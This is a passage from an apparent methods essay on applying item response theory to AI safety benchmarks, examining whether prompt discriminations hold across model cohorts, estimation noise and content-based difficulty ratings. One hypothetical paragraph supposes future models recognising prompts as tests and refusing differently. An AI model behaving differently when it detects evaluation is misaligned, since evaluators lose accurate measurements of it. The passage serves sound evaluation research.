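This is consistent with Lord's argument, which requires a single trait, and shows how much violating that requirement can matter. But the example is deliberately extreme, because few pairs of cohorts will have traits whose correlation changes from strongly positive to strongly negative. If γ only fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the discrimination of the prompt with a₂ = 1 would fall from 1.57 to about 1.4, which the team might never notice. Rupp derived the biases that result from a lack of invariance and found that they had little practical effect under many conditions.

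The derivation also assumes that the omitted trait affects only a few prompts. If half the prompts depended on it, the single fitted trait would be a blend of strictness and spotting that varied with the cohort. The parameters would then change even for a prompt that measures only strictness.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues worked with these data:

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Spread of discriminations (standard deviation ÷ mean) | Items needed for a rank correlation of 0.90 |
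|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | over 3,000 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 |

The last column gives the number of items adaptive testing took for its ranking of ten held-out models to correlate at 0.90 with their ranking on the whole benchmark.

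The benchmarks vary enough to make it doubtful, even before any fitting, that they all measure a single trait. Most test whether a model complies with harmful requests, but WMDP (Bio) is a multiple-choice test of biology that could help someone make a weapon. It counts correct answers as unsafe, so a model can score as safe because it doesn't know the biology. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, which avoids mixing these traits across benchmarks but not within one.

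They consider the assumptions of IRT reasonable for these data, partly because the fitted curves reproduced each item's pass rate closely, with a typical error of 0.04 or less. This is a weak test of the one-trait condition, because the program can adjust each item's difficulty until the pass rate matches, however many traits affect the responses. They themselves describe the comparison as a check on the fit, not a test on new data.

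In their SafetyBench results, about 3,000 questions selected at random gave a rank correlation of 0.97, while about 3,000 selected by the rule that picks whichever question most reduces the models' standard errors gave only 0.82. If one trait explained all the answers and the parameters were right, the most informative questions should have done at least as well as the random ones. Forcing the rule to cover all levels of difficulty raised the correlation to 0.91, so uneven coverage accounts for some of the gap. The rest may mean that the most discriminating questions measure something narrower than the benchmark's seven safety categories, although the choice of questions is also error-prone with only 29 models.

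Spagliardi and colleagues' warning about intrinsic properties seems to conflict with the same paper's recommendation to use a fixed subset of items for repeated evaluations "across evolving model families". They chose their best subsets using the item parameters, so if the parameters are specific to the evaluated models, the choice of items should be too.

Reusing the subset is partly defensible, because it can rank models correctly even after its item parameters have changed, as long as results on it still track results on the full benchmark. The random splits support this for similar models but provide little evidence about later ones. The advice to reuse the subset therefore seems less well founded than the warning that item parameters depend on the models.

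### Whether one trait explains the responses

The omitted-trait argument has force only if safety items do depend on more than one trait. Two studies tested this directly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate 2PL to each of their eight benchmarks, which gave each model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying traits that would explain the correlations between the eight estimates. It included the 134 of their 192 models that had complete enough scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Two factors reached 0.88 on an index of fit for which 0.95 is the usual threshold, and three reached 0.97.

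The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness, so a single general safety trait can't account for the results.

Some of the factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored, rather than tendencies of the models. The four benchmarks that define refusal strictness use a language model as the judge. The two that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, use string matching, which searches the response for set phrases. The contextual harm factor could therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals. Wording would still be an omitted trait in the derivation's sense, since it affects the scores and can vary between cohorts, but it would have little to do with harm.

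HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. The negative sign alone doesn't show that the benchmarks measure two traits, because it depends on the direction of scoring. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, a test of 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the models' ranking on the three benchmarks combined more accurately, with the correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.96.

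Strictness accounts for roughly 45% to 59% of the variance between models on OR-Bench-Hard, based on the squared correlations. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate more strongly, at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard has over 1,300 prompts, so measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the remaining variance. That variance may instead reflect how well models tell harmful requests from ones that only look harmful, since two models can be equally strict with harmful requests and still differ in how many harmless ones they refuse.

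Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted several traits directly to the responses of the 134 models to 5,055 items. They estimated the item parameters on four fifths of the models and checked how well these predicted the response patterns of the remaining fifth. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood of the held-out responses by 14,718, adding a third improved it by 6,794, and adding a fourth by 2,286. The BIC was best with two traits. They conclude that there are at least two traits and that they can't tell from their data whether there is a third.

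This is evidence against putting all eight benchmarks on one scale, but it doesn't show that any single benchmark, or the team's set of 100 harmful requests, mixes several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that also supplied most of the data for Spagliardi and colleagues. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but average pass rates on three of them were between 92% and 94%. So they looked within the fourth, HarmBench, which had 81 models, 398 usable items and a pass rate of 67%.

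HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On each of five random splits, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various statistical models to the rest and compared their predictions for the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actual outcomes. The best one-trait model scored 0.322, and a model with one trait for each of the three kinds of request scored 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from about 72% to 77%.

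The one-trait 2PL did far worse, at 0.470, but this is probably due more to the software than to HarmBench. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a properly fitted 2PL should match the training data at least as well, but this one matched them much less well. The comparison between 0.322 and 0.258 is fairer.

Copyright accounts for much of the gap. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, whereas the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. Memorisation is a real example of an omitted trait. Copyright prompts will seem to discriminate poorly on strictness in a cohort where the strictest models also memorised the most, and well in a cohort where the strict models memorised little.

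After removing the copyright items, Stewart and colleagues compared one trait with two on the remaining prompts. Two traits still did better on all five splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which moves the typical probability from about 75% to 76%. A single trait may therefore describe a set of ordinary harmful requests well enough for many purposes, which helps the team as long as it keeps its prompts similar in kind.

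Stewart and colleagues limit all these findings to the models on the leaderboard at the time. The number of traits in a benchmark also depends on the set of models, because an analysis can detect a trait only if the models differ on it.

### Fitting more traits

Defenders of invariance can reasonably reply that a₁, a₂ and d never changed in the derivation; only the one-trait summary of them did. If the team measured both strictness and the ability to spot hidden requests, it would recover the same three numbers from either cohort. On this account, the shifting discriminations in the table show that the team fitted the wrong statistical model, not that prompts lack parameters of their own.

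Some practical evidence supports the reply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a separate 25-item test for each of their three factors. On held-out models, the tests recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random items. When they instead spread the same number of items over one pooled test, the rank correlation for the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

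But several traits are harder to estimate and link than one. The largest direct fit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated about 25,000 parameters from only 134 models. These fits also assumed that the traits are uncorrelated within the cohort. Applying that assumption to the cohorts with γ = 0.7 and γ = −0.7 would give different discriminations for each until the two sets of axes were linked. Linking two calibrations requires estimating two numbers with one trait, six with two and twelve with three, all from anchor items or shared models.

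A deeper problem is that the added traits must be the right ones for models that don't exist yet. Suppose that refusal also depends on whether a model recognises the prompt as a test, and that none of the 60 models does. The trait then adds the same constant to every model's log-odds, which becomes part of d in the calibration. No analysis of those 60 models could reveal the trait, however many traits the team allowed. If next year's models differ in whether they recognise tests, and the stricter ones are less likely to, the derivation applies again. A prompt that the team calibrated at a discrimination of 1.00 could have one of 0.28 for those models.

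The published tests show that extra traits improve predictions for current models, but not that those traits would still be sufficient for later ones. Stewart and colleagues hid individual responses, so every model appeared in both the training data and the test data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out whole models, which is a harder test, but those models came from the same pool as the training models.

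The reply also risks becoming true by definition. If a prompt's parameters change, a defender of invariance can always propose a trait that the last analysis missed. The claim of invariance is testable only if the team lists the traits before it sees the new cohort. If the cohort-relative view is right, the claim will often fail that test.

### Discriminations as weights in a model's score

A change in discriminations also changes the scores of the models. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate a model's trait by finding the θ at which

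Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ) = θ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model gave the safe response to item j and 0 if it didn't, and Pⱼ is the probability of a safe response at that θ. The θ on the right comes from assuming that traits follow a standard normal distribution, which pulls estimates towards zero. The discriminations act as weights, as they do in Birnbaum's weighted score.

In a hypothetical test of six prompts, all have d = 0 and a₁ = 1, but only the first three also depend on the omitted trait, with a₂ = 1. Model A refuses only the first three and model B refuses only the last three, so both refuse half of the prompts. With discriminations from the cohort where γ = 0.7, the first three prompts have a weight of 1.57 and the others a weight of 1, so model A's estimate is 0.24 and model B's is −0.24. With discriminations from the cohort where γ = −0.7, the first three have a weight of only 0.28. The same responses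 then give model A an estimate of −0.61 and model B an estimate of 0.61, which reverses their ranking.

Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. In their test of seven open models, however, accuracy and IRT gave mostly the same ranking. On all six benchmarks of Spagliardi and colleagues, the ranking by trait estimate correlated at 0.97 or more with the ranking by plain score. Most differences in item weight average out over hundreds of items, so a new calibration would probably change the ranking on a full benchmark very little.

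Short tests have less protection, and so do models near the top of the scale. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this as extra resolution, since models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart. On 1,000 items, those scores correspond to about 43 unsafe responses and one, respectively, so the distance between the two models depends heavily on the parameters of a few dozen prompts. Because most of the cohort answered nearly every prompt safely, a handful of laxer models must have supplied much of the evidence for those parameters. Replacing those laxer models could change the order of the safest ones.

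## The view that item properties should be read from the item's content

On a third view, item properties should come from the item's content, without using any model's responses. For example, a teacher can see that one arithmetic problem takes more steps than another before any pupil attempts either. The team might prefer to describe its prompts this way if replacing a few lax models can reorder the safest ones.

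The case for this view starts from the observation that language models, unlike adults, do not form a stable population (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*). The supplement to the *Nature* version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two factor analyses of benchmark scores, done a few months apart. One found three underlying abilities and the other found a single general one, most likely because they sampled different models.

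A cohort is also less necessary when testing language models. Testers supplement each person's answers with information from other people's because a person can answer perhaps 50 questions in a sitting. A language model can answer 16,000, which is enough to study it by itself.

### How General Scales works

Zhou and colleagues began by writing 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The remaining two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

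OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then rated each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every rubric. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for reasoning about other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues fit a separate profile for each language model. For a given demand, they keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses one half. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this gave an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions. The calculation uses no other model's answers, so new releases can't change this result.

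The mix of easy and hard questions shouldn't change a model's ability either. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's profile still depends on how the demands are correlated across the chosen questions. Many level 4 science questions may also need level 4 logic, which would lower the science estimate of a model that is weak in logic. This is the omitted-trait problem again, but with the correlation in the questions instead of the models.

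The levels also refer to a population, but one of people. Roughly, a question is at level 3 if a group would need 1,000 (10³) people to have a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly. Human abilities change far more slowly than language models do, but the ratings are judgments about what such a group could do, not measurements.

### Predicting answers to new questions

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 language models. Each classifier used a question's 19 numbers to predict whether its model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.5.

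The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for benchmarks left out of it. A Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture properties of questions that carry over to new tasks and benchmarks.

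They carried over less well for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail. Although an open-ended scale doesn't saturate, researchers still have to find questions for its upper levels.

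Much of the predictive power comes from a general impression of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and that rating alone gave an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both of the harder tests. The full set of ratings added only about 0.05 to the AUROC on new benchmarks.

### Intervals for propensities

General Scales measures what a model can do, and Zhou and colleagues leave safety demands to future work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend the method to propensities, which a model can have too much of as well as too little. Each item has an interval of acceptable levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, instead of a single difficulty.

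One of their items offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so an unbiased model takes the $500. GPT-4.1 worked out the interval by moving away from 0 one level at a time and checking whether a model at that level would still choose the unbiased option. It gave this item an interval from −1 to +3, which means that a mildly risk-seeking model or a cautious model of any degree still takes the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking model gambles.

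Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 such items on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a willingness to make claims about things one doesn't know. Twelve language models answered them, once without special instructions and once under each of seven system prompts that asked for trait levels from −3 to +3. Each model's estimated trait level is the one that makes its own choices most probable, given the intervals. Even the steepness of the response curve is calculated from the interval's width, not estimated from a cohort.

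The measured levels mostly followed the levels requested in the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. The scale therefore responds when a model is told to change, but this is easier than measuring the leanings that models acquire in training. Without instructions, GPT-4o was estimated to be risk-seeking, at −1.34, but the fit was no better than assuming the same success rate on every item. The fit was good under the strongest instruction to avoid risk.

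They also tested whether propensity ratings help predict answers on six ordinary benchmarks from Zhou and colleagues' collection. Adding them to the 18 capability ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training, with gains for ten of twelve models. On benchmarks included in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The improvement on left-out benchmarks is probably real but small. Because this test measured correct answers to exam-style questions, it is only indirect evidence that rated intervals would predict refusals.

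### Changing the rater

A rating that changed with the rater would merely swap one kind of dependence for another. Zhou and colleagues repeated their ratings with two other language models and compared all three with the consensus of five people. Agreement is measured on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good:

| Rater | Agreement with people | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
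|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

The two stronger raters are nearly interchangeable by this measure, and even the smallest scores only about 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions also had little effect on GPT-4o's ratings, and agreement between the two rounds was 0.92.

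However, the averages hide some large disagreements. For knowledge of the formal sciences, agreement with people was only 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. On one question about the results of fertilisation, people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4. Similar AUROCs don't prove that the ratings are the same, because a classifier trained on one rater's numbers can adjust to that rater's habits. A stricter test would train the classifier on GPT-4o's ratings and then apply it to DeepSeek-V3's.

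The rater may also share blind spots with the models it helps to test. GPT-4o was both a rater and one of the 15 test-takers. On the items that people also rated, its disagreements with the human raters were almost unrelated to its own failures, with an average correlation of −0.06. This is reassuring for capabilities, but a rubric for refusal prompts would probably be more vulnerable to shared blind spots, because a language model judging how harmful a request is draws on the same training that determines whether it refuses.

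### Predicting calibrated parameters from text

An intermediate approach uses the cohort only once, for the original calibration. In its work on amortized evaluation, Stanford CRFM also trains a predictor to estimate Rasch difficulties from the questions' text, so a new question gets a difficulty without any model having to answer it. "Amortized" means that the effort of the original calibration is spread over all later questions.

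The linear logistic test model, an older method from psychometrics, makes the same idea explicit. It computes an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands:

b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q is a demand that someone reads from the item, and the weights w come from a cohort's responses. Suppose that the team rates its refusal prompts for harmfulness and for how well they disguise the request, and that this year's models give

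b = 1 − 0.8 × harm + 0.6 × disguise

A prompt with a harm rating of 3 and a disguise rating of 2 has a difficulty of −0.2. If developers then train their models on disguised requests and the weight on disguise falls to 0.1, the difficulty becomes −1.2, although neither the prompt nor its ratings have changed. The predictor would keep returning −0.2 until the team recalibrated.

The weight of a demand read from the text seems to vary between models. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the 19 numbers by their usefulness for predicting success, logical reasoning came second for Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's. It was not in the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned from that larger model's outputs. These rankings are only rough evidence, because correlated demands can predict success in each other's place.

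### Discrimination is harder to read

All of these results concern difficulty, or the chance of success. The team also wants to know which prompts discriminate, and here the evidence is much less favourable. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* uses 793 reading questions whose discriminations come from tests on students. Discrimination here means the correlation between answering a question correctly and the total score. The questions span four levels of English, and the rank correlations below compare only questions at the same level:

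| Method | Rank correlation with human discrimination |
|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly, median of 168 attempts | 0.01 |
| Asking directly, best of the 168 | 0.17 |
| Training text models on other questions' discriminations, three methods | −0.08 to 0.01 |
| Computing discrimination from language models' own answers | 0.23 |
| Predicting from the question's difficulty for students | 0.25 |

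The 168 attempts came from 42 language models with four prompts each. The models received the passage, the question, the options and the correct answer, and had to estimate the question's discrimination. Giving some of them examples with known values taught them the usual range but did not improve their ranking of questions at the same level.

The intermediate approach, training on known values, failed for discrimination. The text models reached correlations of 0.16 to 0.22 when all four levels were pooled, but only because easier levels have higher discriminations on average. A team that checked its predictor on such a mixed set could easily think that it worked.

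The better result, a correlation of 0.23, came from treating the 42 models as students. For each question, the researchers correlated whether a model answered correctly with its score on the other questions at that level. This method needs a varied population. Using the four prompts given to a single model produced a correlation of about zero, and leaving out one model family at a time gave results between 0.17 and 0.25. The most successful way to estimate discrimination without human data therefore depended on the choice of models, which reading item properties from content was meant to avoid.

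The study leaves open whether discrimination can be predicted from an item's text. Its training set was small, and a correlation of 0.23 is too weak for calibration. The features that separate students may also be harder to detect in text than those that separate language models. But discrimination depends on who responds as well as on what the item asks, so there is reason to expect that text alone won't be enough to predict it.

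### Choosing prompts by their ratings

Rating the team's 100 prompts for harmfulness would still have some advantages over calibration. A prompt that all 60 models refuse would get a rating, whereas calibration would discard it. The ratings would also stay the same when new models arrive, and the team could use them to write new prompts for each cohort.

The team loses information about whether current models differ on a prompt. A rubric describes what a prompt asks for, but two requests with a harm rating of 3 can differ greatly in how well they separate models. Every developer may have trained its models to refuse one of them, while developers' policies diverge on the other. General Scales has no discrimination parameter for individual items, because the slope it fits describes one model's curve across many questions. Harm ratings would therefore miss the tenfold differences in discrimination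 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, which amount to hundredfold differences in peak information.

This loss would matter less if the ratings could accurately locate prompts near the models' own trait levels. The team could then keep the prompts that split the models most evenly, a crude method that worked well for Spagliardi and colleagues. But how evenly a prompt splits the models depends on their responses, and a six-level harm scale could identify such prompts only roughly. The team could use ratings to shortlist prompts across the whole range of harm, but it would still have to run the shortlist on actual models to find the 20 prompts that separate them.

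## Whether the changes are only noise from having few models

Suppose the team calibrates a prompt on 60 models and gets a discrimination of 1.4, then calibrates it on 60 others and gets 0.7. On the cohort-relative view, the prompt may really separate the first set better. A defender of invariance can reply that the true value is 1 for both sets and that both estimates are inaccurate.

Noise from having few models is often a plausible explanation for the changes. With 60 models, the standard error of a typical discrimination is about 0.34, so the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.48. A gap of 0.7 or more would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so about 15 of the team's 100 prompts would show one even if no prompt's true discrimination had changed.

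### Errors in discrimination and difficulty

The standard error comes from Fisher information again, this time about the item instead of the model. For an item with difficulty 0, each response adds θ²P(1 − P) to the information about a. If a is 1 and the models' traits follow a standard normal distribution, this averages about 0.144 per model, so the standard error for N models is 1/√(0.144N). Here are approximate standard errors for items with a = 1:

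| Models in the cohort | Error in a, item with b = 0 | Error in a, item with b = 2 | Error in b, item with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These figures are calculated as if the traits were known. The team has to estimate the traits from the same responses, so its real errors would be somewhat larger.

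Takayama and Shimizu estimated all parameters jointly in simulations with 100 items and 25 to 1,000 respondents. With 100 or more respondents, the errors in both parameters closely followed a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of respondents. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models, so the team would need 240 instead of 60.

The constant was smaller when the simulated respondents gave probabilities instead of right or wrong answers. Adding 50 such respondents to 100 ordinary ones improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more ordinary ones. The team could approximate these probabilities by sampling each prompt many times and recording how often each model refuses. The gain would probably be smaller than in the simulation, because simulated respondents with the same trait level always had the same expected response to an item.

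The errors in discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) are similar in size, but they make the discrimination estimates less reliable if items vary less in discrimination than in difficulty. Suppose that difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and log-discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 60 models, real differences between items would then account for about 93% of the variance in the estimated difficulties, but only about 44% of the variance in the estimated log-discriminations.

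Difficulties can be very stable in large cohorts. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.992 between the difficulties of 14,042 MMLU questions calibrated separately on two random cohorts of 500 open models each. The 1,000 models came from only 869 distinct checkpoints, so some checkpoints probably appeared in both cohorts, which would raise the correlation slightly.

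Items with nearly flat curves are an exception, because the point where such a curve crosses one half is hard to locate. When Takayama and Shimizu calibrated MMLU on 6,544 model entries, a few of these items still dominated the overall error in difficulty.

### Perfect splits and priors

In a small cohort, the best-fitting discrimination can also be infinite. With six models at trait levels −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0, there is a 38% chance that the three stricter models all refuse and the three laxer ones all comply. A steeper curve always fits those responses better, because their probability rises from 0.38 with a = 2 to 0.84 with a = 5 and 0.99 with a = 10. With ten models at each level, the chance that all 60 respond this way is about 1 in 18,000.

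Analysts prevent runaway estimates with priors, assumptions about plausible values made before looking at the responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used separate priors to make extreme values unlikely for the discrimination and for the intercept, which is the log-odds of the scored response at θ = 0. With these priors, a prompt that splits the models perfectly gets a high but finite discrimination.

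With very few models, restraining the discriminations may not be enough to prevent a failed fit. The failed 15-model fit in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* included a penalty that pulled every discrimination towards 1. The largest discrimination was only 1.70, but the trait estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1, far outside the usual range of about −3 to 3 on a standardised scale.

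### How selection exaggerates discrimination

Even if all the slope estimates are finite, the highest ones will be too high on average. Some of those prompts really are steep, but others only look steep because random error raised their estimates.

The size of this selection bias follows from a short calculation. Let t be the amount by which a prompt's true log-discrimination exceeds the average, and let e be the error in its estimate. The team sees only the apparent advantage, x = t + e. If t and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the average true advantage of prompts with apparent advantage x is

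E(t | x) = x · Var(t) / [Var(t) + Var(e)]

With a standard deviation of 0.3 for the true values and 0.4 for the errors, which is realistic for 60 models, this gives

E(t | x) = x · 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36x

The selected prompts therefore keep, on average, only 36% of their apparent advantage.

If the team picks the top 20 of its 100 prompts, those prompts' average apparent advantage is about 0.70 on the log scale, or twice the discrimination of a typical prompt. Their true average advantage is about 0.25, or only 1.3 times the typical discrimination. Because peak information is proportional to a², the team would expect these prompts to give four times the information of a typical prompt but would get about 1.7 times.

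Suppose the team recalibrates the 20 prompts on another 60 models from the same population. The new errors are independent of the earlier selection, so the typical estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.3 times the average. Anyone who ignored estimation error would conclude that the prompts had become less discriminating. Across all 100 prompts, the two sets of estimated log-discriminations would correlate at only 0.36, even though each prompt's true discrimination is the same in both cohorts.

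Noise also makes items look more varied than they are. In this example, prompts two standard deviations above and below the average differ about sevenfold in estimated discrimination but only about threefold in true discrimination. The tenfold differences on the safety benchmarks may be somewhat exaggerated too, even though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors.

In *Embodied-BenchForge*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relied on discriminations from a much smaller cohort of 11 models. Their system automatically writes test items for robots and other embodied AI, checks them, and repairs or rejects the bad ones. They counted an item as highly discriminating if a 2PL with restrained parameters estimated its discrimination (a) at 0.7 or higher. On a drone benchmark, 49.4% of items reached this level, compared with 36.7% without the step that uses IRT to diagnose weak items.

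With 11 models and no prior, the estimated discrimination of an item whose true discrimination is 1 has a standard error of about 0.8, so many items were probably estimated on the wrong side of the 0.7 cutoff. If the same models' responses were used for both the diagnosis and the final count, selection bias alone would produce some of the improvement.

### The split-half test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the loss on real safety items. They divided their models at random into two halves of at most 96 and fitted a separate 2PL to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the second. These are the averages over ten random splits:

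| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, an AdvBench item estimated at 4.0 in one half would typically be estimated at about 1.1 in the other. The models were split at random, so both halves represent the same population, and population dependence can't explain the drop.

The loss on AdvBench is even larger than the calculation above predicts. The 25 items are the top 5% of the benchmark, and errors of 0.4 would have left them with about half of their estimated discrimination. A likely reason is near-perfect splits, which can produce very large values in one half that don't recur in the other.

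The improvement with priors is harder to interpret because priors also lower the inflated starting values. In the example with 20 selected prompts, the typical discrimination fell from 2.0 to 1.3 times the average, so 64% of it remained. If a prior had shrunk every apparent advantage to 36% of its size in both calibrations, the typical discrimination would have fallen from 1.29 to 1.10 times the average. In that case 85% would have remained, even though the team would have selected the same prompts.

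Priors can also improve the selection itself. They shrink estimates with little evidence the most, so a prompt that looks steep because of a few lucky responses may be replaced by one with more evidence. The percentages in the table combine both effects. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which suggests they acted mainly on extreme estimates.

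Even with priors, the best items lost between a quarter and a third of their discrimination. So if the team's 20 prompts lose 30% of their discrimination on next year's models, that alone is no reason to think the new models respond to them differently.

### Random splits as a control

Any comparison between developers or release dates needs a baseline for how much two calibrations differ by chance. Randomly splitting the models into groups of the same size provides one.

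Suppose that 35 of the team's 60 models are old and 25 are new. The team calibrates the prompts on each group, puts the two calibrations on one scale, and finds that the discriminations correlate at 0.30. It then splits the same 60 models at random into groups of 35 and 25 and repeats the comparison 1,000 times. If most of the random splits give correlations between 0.20 and 0.50, the correlation between old and new models is in the range that chance would produce. If 990 of them give a correlation above 0.30, chance is a poor explanation for the low correlation between old and new models.

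The groups must be the same sizes as those in the real comparison, because a calibration on 25 models is noisier than one on 30. The team should also use the same program, priors and rules for dropping items throughout. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a similar procedure for language models that grade students' answers. The procedure splits the graders at random ten times, fits each half separately, and gives both sets of difficulties the same mean and standard deviation before comparing them.

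Leaving out one model at a time is a much weaker check. If a team calibrates its items on 12 models and then again without one of them, the two calibrations share 11 models and therefore most of their errors. Even if all the items were equally difficult, so that the estimates differed only through noise, the two sets of estimates would correlate at about √(11/12), or 0.96.

Random splits are an imperfect baseline for a split by date. New models may be clustered at the strict end of the scale, and discrimination estimates are noisier for a clustered group than for a varied group of the same size. The estimates from a split by date could therefore agree less than those from random splits even if no item's true parameters had changed.

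The team can check for this with simulated data. It fits one set of item parameters to all 60 models, uses them to simulate responses for the 35 old and 25 new models at their estimated trait levels, and calibrates each group separately on its simulated responses. The same item parameters generate both groups' responses, so any disagreement between the two calibrations must come from estimation. If the calibrations on real data disagree much more than the simulated ones, neither group size nor the bunching explains it.

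Random halves may also agree too well, because close relatives of the same model can end up on both sides.

### Errors that depend on the estimation method

Simulations can also test the estimation programs. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and distributions of model capability from six widely used benchmarks and generated responses under three IRT models.

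They compared four methods. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of traits. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, and variational inference approximates the range of plausible values more quickly. The fourth method trains a neural network to estimate the parameters.

Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale better could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there are few models or their traits are not normally distributed. Benchmark data often have both problems. Models' capabilities can be skewed or form clusters, and safety scores can be extremely skewed, as on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark.

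A poor choice of estimation method can distort item parameters more than a small cohort does. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the same 2PL to the same responses twice, once with variational inference and once by searching for the single most probable set of parameters. The two sets of discriminations had an average rank correlation of only 0.13, because variational inference had pushed them towards zero. Difficulties in the Rasch model correlated at 0.93 between the two methods. Two teams using different programs could therefore report very different discriminations for the same items and models.

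### A change too large to be noise

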